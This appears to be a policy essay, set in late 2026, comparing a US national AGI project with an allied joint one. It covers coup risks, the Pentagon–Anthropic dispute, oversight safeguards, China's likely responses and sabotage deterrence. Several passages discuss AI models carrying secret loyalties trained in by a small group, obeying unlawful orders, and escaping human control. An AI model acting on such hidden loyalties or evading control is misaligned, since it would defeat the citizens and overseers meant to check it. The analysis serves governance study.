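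Legal protection is more modest but easier to get. A treaty alone would be weak, because in American law a later act of Congress can override it, and presidents have left treaties without asking Congress, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Members could insist that Congress also pass a law exempting them from export licenses for the project's models. As a precedent, Congress told the State Department under AUKUS to exempt Britain and Australia from licenses for much of their defense trade with the United States if their own export controls were good enough, and the department did so in 2024. A president who wanted to cut off a member would then have to persuade Congress or lose in court, which should delay the cutoff.

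A statute would help if an administration were merely impatient or frightened, as in June, which is the likelier case. It would not restrain a government that had stopped obeying its courts. Allies can also limit their losses by taking their benefits early. If they insist on using each model as the project finishes it, and keep their own people in the research teams and their own data centers running, they will be only months behind when an American government withdraws. Allies that agree to wait for a share of the profits after AGI may have nothing but a claim against a country that no longer needs them.

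## Whether partners would prevent abuse of power

If the US government alone controlled the strongest AI, it might be able to ignore its own citizens as well as its allies. Whoever directed the project could use the AI to watch or silence political opponents, or to attack other states. They could also take reckless risks, such as releasing an untested model, because nobody else could stop them. Belfield ranks a national project worst at preventing misuse and an allied one best, because he expects partners to restrain the people in charge.

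### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

Leaders who seize power illegally need many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. On 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force. Enough lawmakers got into the building to vote 190 to 0 against the decree, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after announcing it.

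Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove a check on leaders, who now need the cooperation of soldiers, analysts and civil servants. If AI systems do that work, a leader needs only the AI and the few people who control it. The AI might openly obey whoever heads the organization using it, even when an order breaks the law. Someone could also train a secret loyalty into a model, and that loyalty would spread to every agency that used the model. Or a small group could keep to itself the best systems for hacking, weapons design and planning.

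A government whose AI mostly writes code and reports still needs soldiers, so a coup of this kind is probably some way off. Less advanced AI would be enough for mass surveillance. The East German secret police employed about 91,000 people full time to watch a country of 16 million, and much of their work was reading, listening and filing. AI models can already do a lot of that, so a government could use them to monitor its opponents long before it could replace its army.

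### One project or several

In a paper for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson ask what would change if Western governments merged all the companies building AGI into one project. The companies would race each other less, but this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can also race and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

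The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A merged project might have a longer lead, and so more time to pause at a dangerous stage, unless bureaucracy slowed it down. But a government that had merged the companies to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause.

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. There would be no rival developer with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, so a secret loyalty would be easier to hide. The public would probably have less access to advanced AI, because the project would not have to sell its best models to keep up with competitors. The project would also be closer to the White House, since a president can give one project more attention than five.

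Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that merging projects into one would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They are very uncertain about this and, among other things, could not determine how merging would affect theft. A single project could have safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. But the project could drop these policies, whereas a company that stops selling good models loses its customers. Hadshar and Davidson had not seen a plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules.

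They also list ways they could be wrong, of which the relative size of the risks may matter most. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10 percent, which is lower than many estimates. Suppose a merger cut this risk by a fifth but raised the risk of dictatorship by 3 percentage points, and both outcomes were equally bad. Someone who put the first risk at 10 percent should oppose the merger, because it would remove 2 points of that risk and add 3 of the other. Someone who put it at 40 percent should favor the merger, because it would remove 8 points.

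Another good reply to Hadshar and Davidson is that they compare a merged project with well-regulated companies. Good regulation is hard, as they acknowledge, and the accord of September 2026 is voluntary. If the realistic alternative is several companies racing under weak rules, merging them looks better. But poor regulation is also a reason to doubt a merger, because the government that failed to regulate the companies would run the project.

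Hadshar and Davidson disagree with supporters who say that a merger is inevitable and that governments should therefore plan a good one now. They argue that rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but that if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, a second developer could split the market and still make money. They are more concerned that one developer could automate its own research and leave the others far behind. One of their remedies would require the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. That would keep competitors close, but every sale would create another copy of the weights that could be stolen.

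Belfield's plan eventually brings the remaining Western projects into the partnership. A joint project could therefore involve more governments but leave fewer competitors, and the partners would then have to provide the scrutiny that rival companies provide now.

### What allies would see, and whether they could leave

Belfield expects the US government to notify and consult allies but then decide for itself, without giving them formal votes. He thinks allies would still have influence through what the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice", the ability to object, and "exit", the ability to leave. The United States would have to keep most members reasonably satisfied or lose their contributions. Belfield also expects that having to explain decisions to partners would make it harder for one person to take a very risky step alone.

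**Would partners know?** Belfield points out that members would have to share some information about each large training run, such as its length, computing power and data, which would make it hard to train a major model in secret. But most abuse would involve using an existing model. Officials could have a finished model search Americans' messages without a new training run, and giving it a hidden loyalty might take a tiny fraction of the original computing power. Close allies can also miss plans for an ordinary coup. The United States had about 28,500 troops in South Korea when Yoon declared martial law, and American officials said they had received no warning.

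To detect abuse, allies would need records of how agencies use the models, and experts who could test the versions in use. The US government would resist giving them this access because the records would also reveal military and intelligence work. A compromise might let a few cleared allied inspectors read the records inside the United States. Unlike American staff, these inspectors could report to a government that the president does not control.

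Allies' threat to leave would be weakest near the end of the project, when the AI is most powerful. If allies paid 40 percent of the cost of a five-year project, in equal amounts each year, and left after one year, the United States would have to replace 32 percent of the total budget. If they left with six months to go, it would have to replace 4 percent, and an embargo on new chips would also come too late. The threat would remain useful for longer if progress were gradual and each new model needed many more chips.

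An ally that leaves the project also gives up its access and its inspectors. Hirschman warned that exit can weaken voice, or objection from within, because the members who care most about a problem are often the first to go. A country that quit in protest might leave the project to members less willing to object.

The record of surveillance gives some reason to doubt that allies would object to abuse of power inside the United States. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Allies complained mostly about spying on themselves. Britain, the NSA's closest intelligence partner, led no campaign against the phone records program, and Chancellor Angela Merkel of Germany protested strongly after reports that the NSA had tapped her own phone. An American court ruled the phone records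 program illegal in 2015, and Congress ended it that year.

Allies would have more reason to object if the United States planned to use AI against another country, but even then they might only make the plan harder to carry out. In 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory, and the United States invaded from the south instead.

Belfield's argument is stronger for reckless risk-taking than for domestic abuse. If American officials released an AI they could not control, it would endanger people in London and Tokyo as well as Washington, so allied governments would have a direct interest in demanding more tests. An American president's surveillance of his opponents would not threaten allied governments in the same way, and many would hesitate to confront the country that defends them.

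### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the best available evidence on whether a company can restrain a government. Anthropic supplied the Pentagon with Claude Gov, a version of its Claude model for government use. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two limits, on "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California* explains that the company considered AI too unreliable for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake.

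In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, and raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to obtain its model without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

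The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that companies in the military supply chain could not do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense. In March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. It did so under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

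| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Result | The designation is void, as is the ban on unrelated business | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it |

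Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's justification rested on a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. The memorandum was based on the assumption that Anthropic could still reach its models through a back door after delivery, a claim the government later dropped. Lin's order still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

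The appeals court in Washington held that the second law does not require bad intentions. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that restrictions trained into Claude might stop the model from doing military work the Pentagon considered necessary. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

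In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will likely agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). News coverage up to 4 December reports no decision.

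### What a company's refusal can achieve

Anthropic refused to change its terms and survived being excluded as punishment. The company claims that the exclusion lost it billions of dollars in business, but it still raised $81.3 billion in its November stock market listing, more than any company before it, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It could refuse because most of its customers were outside the military. A company that depended on a government AGI project for its chips and income would be in a much weaker position to refuse.

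The refusal did not stop the Pentagon from using AI. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Anthropic could not monitor Claude Gov or intervene in its use, so it had to rely on its contract and the model's training to enforce the two limits. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models.

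This complicates the case for keeping several developers. Suppose each company has a 50 percent chance of refusing an abusive order, independently of the others.

| Number of companies | Chance that at least one refuses | Chance that all refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 94% | 6% |

With four companies instead of one, the public is much more likely to learn of the order from a company that openly refuses it, but the government is also much more likely to find one that complies. If there were only one developer, its refusal could stop the abuse, so the government would have a far stronger motive to overcome that refusal, for instance by taking the company over. In practice, companies also watch each other, so punishing the first one to refuse may persuade the others to comply.

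The courts reduced the punishment but did not remove it. Lin voided the ban on unrelated business, the part most likely to ruin a smaller company. But the government "only had to win once" to create risks for Anthropic and its customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court also excused the Pentagon's failure to give advance notice as a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). A company that expects the same treatment may give in to the government before a court hears its case.

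The September ruling also affects one possible defense against coups, training models to refuse to help with them. Mondaq notes that under the ruling, ordinary training and safety limits can count as "manipulation" if they might disrupt a government function. The Pentagon could answer that a coup is illegal, so a company that accepts all lawful uses gives up nothing important. But government lawyers would decide what was lawful at the time, and a president planning a coup would choose lawyers who agreed with him.

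### The charge that companies are unaccountable

The Pentagon has a serious argument that a country's armed forces should not depend on the opinions of Anthropic's executives, whom nobody elected. According to Freedom Bunker, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in November that the company's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. If he is right, the terms were much broader than the two limits described in the court cases and restricted a good deal of ordinary military work.

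Companies have affected wars before by refusing to provide a service. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to the area around Sevastopol for a drone attack on the Russian fleet, because he feared the attack would escalate the war. Whether or not he was right, voters in Ukraine and the United States had no say in the decision.

A company's right to refuse is easier to defend when its customers have alternatives. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic, so the refusal did not decide American policy on autonomous weapons. If Anthropic had been the only developer of advanced AI, the same refusal would have nearly decided that policy. Merging the companies would therefore strengthen the charge of unaccountability, unless the government also took control. Company leaders could also abuse the AI, and the coup paper treats them as a danger alongside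 heads of state.

The restraint companies offer also has gaps. Anthropic's surveillance limit protected only Americans, so it would not have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Germans or Japanese. Allied governments, by contrast, mostly object when their own people are the targets. A project with both kinds of partner might therefore prevent more kinds of abuse than a project with only one. Writing the forbidden uses into a statute would be safer still, because the limits would not depend on the beliefs of a company's executives.

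### Safeguards inside a national project

A national project would still operate under American law, even though it would have no allied members to answer to. Supporters can cite the phone records case to argue that Congress and the courts have more power over a president than any foreign government does.

**Congress** can refuse to fund the project. It could approve money one year at a time, forbid particular domestic uses and demand reports on how agencies use the models. Secrecy is the main obstacle to this oversight. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation into waste in war production, asked about a huge plant in Washington state, the Manhattan Project's site at Hanford. The secretary of war told him that it was secret, and Truman dropped the matter. Congress would also have less control if the project could earn its own money, which is one reason that Hadshar and Davidson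 suggest limiting its rights to make profits, lobby and invest in media companies.

**Courts** can order the government to stop, as Lin did, but only if somebody sues. Anthropic knew what the government had done to it and could afford good lawyers. People under secret surveillance usually have neither advantage. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to one surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. Four months later, Snowden's disclosures about the phone records program gave other plaintiffs the evidence they needed to challenge it.

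**Inspectors general** are officials inside agencies who investigate waste and abuse and report to Congress. Unlike judges, they can start an inquiry without a lawsuit, and those in the intelligence agencies are cleared to see secret work. But a president can fire them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 in one night without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

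**Whistleblower protection** helps staff report abuse that outsiders can't see. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about Trump's phone call with the Ukrainian president. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress. The complaint reached lawmakers in September and led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump fired the inspector general the following April. The system worked, but it took weeks, and a fast-moving AI project might not leave that much time.

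All four safeguards depend on people inside the project noticing abuse and reporting it. If AI replaces most of the staff, there will be fewer potential witnesses. Congress could compensate by requiring tamper-resistant records of every use of the strongest models. These records would go automatically to congressional committees and to an inspector whom the president could remove only for misconduct, though the Supreme Court might strike down that limit on removal. In a joint project, allied inspectors could receive the same records. A president who wanted to hide abuse would then have to deceive several institutions or visibly cut off their access.

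## How China would respond to a national or a joint project

Safeguards that satisfy Americans and their allies may do little to reassure China, which would have no vote in the project, no inspectors inside it and no access to its models. Chinese leaders might fear that the United States would use superintelligence to disable their nuclear forces, ruin their economy or bring down their government.

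According to Belfield, a rival that didn't expect to win a race would have three options. It could accept American dominance, reach an agreement with the United States, or threaten escalating coercion. The threats could include sanctions, espionage, cyberattacks, blockades and even military strikes. A rival that thought it could win would race. Estimates from 2026 put China's best models anywhere from level with the American ones to about eight months behind, so its leaders may still believe they can catch up.

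China can also pursue several options at once. In November 2026 it was discussing AI safety with Washington while threatening countermeasures against new American restrictions on chips. It could also stop selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that China's suspension of its export ban on these minerals was due to expire that month. China would probably try pressure of this kind long before it considered attacking a data center.

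### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence invites sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a US project to build advanced AI would threaten other states whether it succeeded or failed. If it succeeded, its AI might locate the submarines and mobile missile launchers that a rival needs for nuclear retaliation. If it failed and humans lost control of the AI, every country would be in danger. Rivals would therefore want to stop the project before it finished. They could start by secretly interfering with training runs and, if that failed, attack the data centers.

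Hendrycks and his coauthors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. In their view, no state would dare to bid openly for dominance, because its rivals would wreck the attempt. They therefore oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI, as Fortune (2025) reported.

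MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Mutual assured destruction deters countries from using weapons they already have, and a nuclear attack is hard to miss. MAIM is supposed to deter a country from developing dangerous AI, so its rivals would have to recognize such a project from the outside while it was under way. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, 2025) questions whether states could detect such a project reliably, and whether attacks would stop one that spread its computing over many sites.

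AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes two ways detection could fail. A state could miss a decisive advance, or it could mistake ordinary work for a threat and sabotage it. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose that one large training run in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and that an intelligence agency detects 90 percent of these but also raises the alarm over 10 percent of harmless runs. Only about a third of its alarms would then be justified.

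Spreading a project's computing across several sites would make an attack less likely to succeed. Destroying a project's only cluster might delay it by a year or more, but a project with ten sites and copies of its weights could recover faster. The attacker also couldn't be sure it had found every site. However, dispersal would make theft harder to prevent, since a single site is easier to guard against spies.

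Good security causes a similar problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that deterrence by sabotage works only if projects are secure enough to keep terrorists out but open enough for rival states to observe and disrupt them. A project at SL5 would be much harder to observe or disrupt. If secret sabotage stopped working, the only remaining threat would be missile strikes, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable.

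The historical record on preventive attacks is mixed. Hendrycks and his coauthors mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded a secret program to enrich uranium. No nuclear power is known to have bombed another's weapons facilities to stop a program. Attacking American data centers would therefore be extraordinarily risky for China, but its leaders might do it if they thought the alternative was permanent subjection.

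Hendrycks and his coauthors recommend stabilizing deterrence by announcing in advance how each side would escalate, opening data centers to some outside scrutiny, and building them far from cities. Scrutiny would reduce false alarms, and remote sites would save lives in an attack, though they might also make an attack more tempting.

Two of the RAND researchers who questioned MAIM have also worked on ways to reduce the reasons to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint and assurances in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, modeled on measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country confident that it could survive a rival's lead would have less reason to race or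 to strike first. But that confidence might be hard to justify if superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power.

### The Manhattan Trap

Supporters of a national race can answer that the United States should accept these risks because a Chinese superintelligence would be worse. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) disputes this, arguing that the supporters' assumptions, which seem to justify a race, also make it self-defeating.

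The case for racing has two main premises. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. This would require capabilities to advance too quickly for other states to catch up, and the AI to overcome nuclear deterrence. The other premise is that governments understand this and act rationally to ensure their own survival.

Katzke and Futerman argue that three dangers follow from these premises:

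- **War.** If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, China would have good reason to attack the project before it finished.
- **Loss of control.** An AI strong enough to defeat any army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and the sudden jump in capability would leave little time to develop safeguards.
- **The end of democracy.** Whoever controlled the AI would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreign states.

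They see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to race either. The project might stay secret, but this is unlikely because it needs enormous data centers. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning. The race would then be too close for either side to risk slowing down for safety, so the United States would not have the lead that supporters want to use for caution.

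China can keep up at little cost if it can steal the project's research, but it has more reason to use force if it can't.

Both premises can be disputed. Progress may be gradual, in which case other countries could copy each advance and no one would gain a decisive advantage. The small gap between American and Chinese models in 2026 fits this view, though it doesn't rule out a sudden jump once AI can do most AI research. Governments may also see the technology differently than Katzke and Futerman assume. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November, President Trump described AI as almost entirely positive while calling for caution about its dangers, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. A supporter who rejects either premise avoids the trap but also loses the strongest reason to hurry.

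**Can the two sides trust each other?** Many supporters of a race treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint but would race if it expected the other to. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and the country that holds back gets 0. (Read in the usual order, the numbers in their table would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did, so the two payoffs for racing alone are probably the wrong way round.)

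If a country believes its rival will hold back with probability *p*, then with these numbers restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. This threshold depends heavily on how much a country would gain by racing alone.

| Value of racing alone (mutual restraint is worth 10) | Trust needed for restraint to be better |
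|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| More than 10 | No amount is enough |

Someone who expects the United States to win without a war, control the AI and remain a democracy might value victory at more than 10. That person faces a prisoner's dilemma, and verification alone would not make restraint attractive. The two premises are therefore not quite enough to establish the trap, which also depends on how likely the three dangers are. Katzke and Futerman deliberately take no position on how likely losing control is.

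They also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States sees a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers both outcomes equally bad, so it races. An agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent would reverse the decision, even if some risk of cheating remained.

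To verify restraint, inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating but not so much that they learn military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this is easier for superintelligence than for AI in general, because superintelligence projects would need the largest data centers and would not yet be part of the ordinary economy. This is probably too optimistic. American companies are building huge clusters to serve paying customers, and a run that produces a better commercial model could look much like an attempt at superintelligence. Inspectors could measure the size of a run more easily than they could determine its purpose. Katzke and Futerman accept that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would make control harder.

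### Would allied members reassure China?

Belfield thinks a joint project would alarm China less than a national one. He expects China to fear that one national leader could secretly decide to use advanced AI in a surprise attack. In a joint project, that leader would have to persuade allies and companies to go along, and any of them might object or leak the plan.

This protection would be useful, but China could not rely on it. The bombing of Hiroshima came as a surprise despite Roosevelt and Churchill's partnership, because only a handful of British officials knew about the bomb. In October 1956 Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed to attack Egypt and hid the plan from the United States. Adding members makes a leak more likely only if enough people in each one know what is going on. If Washington alone controlled the finished AI, Washington could also use it without asking its partners.

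Belfield's argument about records is stronger. Members of a joint project would have to give each other information about large training runs, and they could share some of it with China, along with edited versions of risk assessments and test results. A national project could produce the same records, but one government could falsify or withhold them more easily than several could.

The project would also grow in stages, with each cluster larger than the last. Belfield argues that this would make it harder for a member to hide a project of similar size. He suggests the project could eventually become the main place for inspections like those in American and Russian nuclear treaties. Some checks could use cryptography to confirm facts about a training run without revealing its contents. Less secrecy might also keep countries from imagining threats. Belfield notes that secrecy contributed to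 false American fears of a Soviet lead in bombers and missiles during the Cold War.

On the other hand, a coalition could look more threatening than the United States alone. Its members would control most of the supply of advanced chips, and Belfield's plan would continue to deny China the best ones. He expects China to object, as it does to existing export controls. China might see the allies less as a restraint on Washington than as evidence of a hostile bloc. Under MAIM, the coalition would have no special protection either, because several democracies with superintelligence could threaten China's survival as much as one could.

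The larger lead that Belfield expects from a joint project could also leave China with less hope of catching up. By Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, a rival that loses hope of winning has more reason to attack, and to attack early.

Suppose China thinks it has a 30 percent chance of matching an American project, and a 30 percent chance that the United States would leave it alone if it fell behind. It would then put its overall chance of remaining secure at 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 51 percent. Now suppose that adding allies widened the American lead and cut China's chance of matching the project to 10 percent. For China to feel equally secure, the allies would also have to make American restraint more believable, raising China's estimate of the chance of being left alone to about 46 percent.

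Placing some of the clusters in allied countries might deter China from attacking them, because a strike on data centers in Britain or Japan would bring it into direct conflict with more countries. But the allies would risk becoming targets, and might demand more say in return. In November Trump said that he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he kept to this, MacAskill's proposal to place half of a joint project's computing power in allied countries would be hard to carry out.

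Belfield ranks the joint project first for avoiding races and keeping the peace. Those rankings are therefore less certain than they seem, though they are reasonable if the members give China evidence it can check and some assurance about how they will use the AI. A coalition that kept its records secret and openly aimed for dominance might be more dangerous than a smaller national project.

### Including China or stopping development

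The most direct way to reassure China would be to make it a member. Chinese scientists inside the project could observe its training runs, which would be better verification than any satellite or outside inspector could provide, but they would also learn how to build the AI. Belfield considers the risk of espionage and theft unacceptable and thinks rivals are unlikely to be invited. Russia belongs to the International Space Station partnership, but since 2011 US law has largely barred NASA from working directly with China, even on civilian space projects.

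MacAskill concedes that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. If China accepted his cap on training runs, he would offer it the same shares and limited access as any other outside country that did so. This offer might appeal to a country that could never afford frontier AI, but China would be giving up a competitive industry for benefits that its main rival could withdraw, so it would probably ask for much more.

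China could also join an agreement without joining a project. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compare four courses and favor one in which countries build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology needed to monitor and stop dangerous AI development. Countries would then use it for an international halt, possibly lasting decades, until researchers could justify continuing.

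| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Lock-in means the world becomes stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a permanent global dictatorship. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, and they believe superintelligence built soon would by default lead to human extinction. Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely would find a halt much less attractive. Barnett and Scher rate a national project as carrying less risk of misuse than light regulation, because it would keep advanced models away from terrorists, but as more likely to cause a war. They do not rate a joint project separately.

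Their scenarios suggest several ways for a national project to lead to a halt:

- **The project stops itself.** Its leaders would need to decide beforehand which test results would show that continuing was too dangerous. They would also need a way to measure their lead, since an eight-month lead allows at most an eight-month pause before a rival that keeps working catches up.
- **A standoff becomes an agreement.** Fear of sabotage might persuade both sides to accept monitoring. Barnett and Scher suggest looking at promises of nonaggression and shared benefits as ways to get there.
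- **The United States wins and stops everyone else.** In their national project, Washington aims for control over AI development worldwide, which it could use to impose a halt. By then it would already have built the AI that the halt was meant to prevent.

The second route is the safest of these if the talks begin before either side is close to superintelligence. It doesn't require a national project, and starting one could make China less willing to negotiate. A supporter of a national project could reply that China will make concessions only if it faces a serious American effort. Both effects are plausible, so a government that wanted an agreement could make an offer and see how China responded before committing money to a race.

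Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt would be hard to set up and would delay the benefits of AI. It would also need some way to catch secret projects as chips and algorithms improved. But the ability to stop would be useful even to people who don't want to stop now. Tracking advanced chips, for example, would help enforce a later agreement and make the chips harder for terrorists to obtain.

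### What the two governments have agreed

In 2026 the United States and China began talks on AI that could eventually lead to such an agreement. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

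On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

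Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

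Bessent was more specific. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. That is broader than what President Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Xi's published words do not include the military commitment Bessent described.

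On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ reported that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. At the summit in Shenzhen he had rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI. He could still accept a deal with China alone, but his remarks make a treaty with many members or an international inspectorate less likely.

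| Subject | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reporting serious incidents | Agreed in principle; no confirmation that the channel works |
| Testing models before release | The US expects an exchange of practices; no common standard |
| AI in major military actions | Human involvement agreed, by the American account |
| Size of training runs | No announced limit |
| Inspection of data centers | No announced arrangement |
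| Sabotage of each other's projects | No announced promise to refrain |
| Building superintelligence | No announced restriction on either side |

Nothing announced so far would stop the United States from starting a national or joint project, or stop China from trying to sabotage one, but a working channel between the two governments could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a Chinese training run failed because of a software fault, for example, Beijing might suspect American sabotage and want to ask before retaliating. The channel would help only if the other government answered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defense minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

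The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A modest next step would be for the two countries to give each other advance notice of training runs above an agreed size. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1988, promising at least 24 hours' notice before they launched long-range ballistic missiles. Notice of a training run would be harder to check than notice of a missile launch, but it would reveal little about the model and would make some false alarms less likely.

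## Starting with a pilot, and the Genesis Mission as a test case

The United States doesn't have to commit to a full AGI project at the start. Belfield proposes building his allied partnership in five phases, so that governments and companies could increase their investment gradually and stop if early results were bad. The closest existing program is the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy and other agencies use AI to speed up scientific research. It already has companies and one allied government as partners.

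### The five phases

Belfield describes what would happen in each phase but says little about how members would know whether to continue. This table takes its decisions from Belfield and adds tests that members could use to make them.

| Phase | Decision | Evidence to require first | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree on a pilot | Who joins, who pays, which companies take part and where the cluster goes | Signed terms on access and withdrawal; money that legislatures have approved | Members sign a declaration but order no chips |
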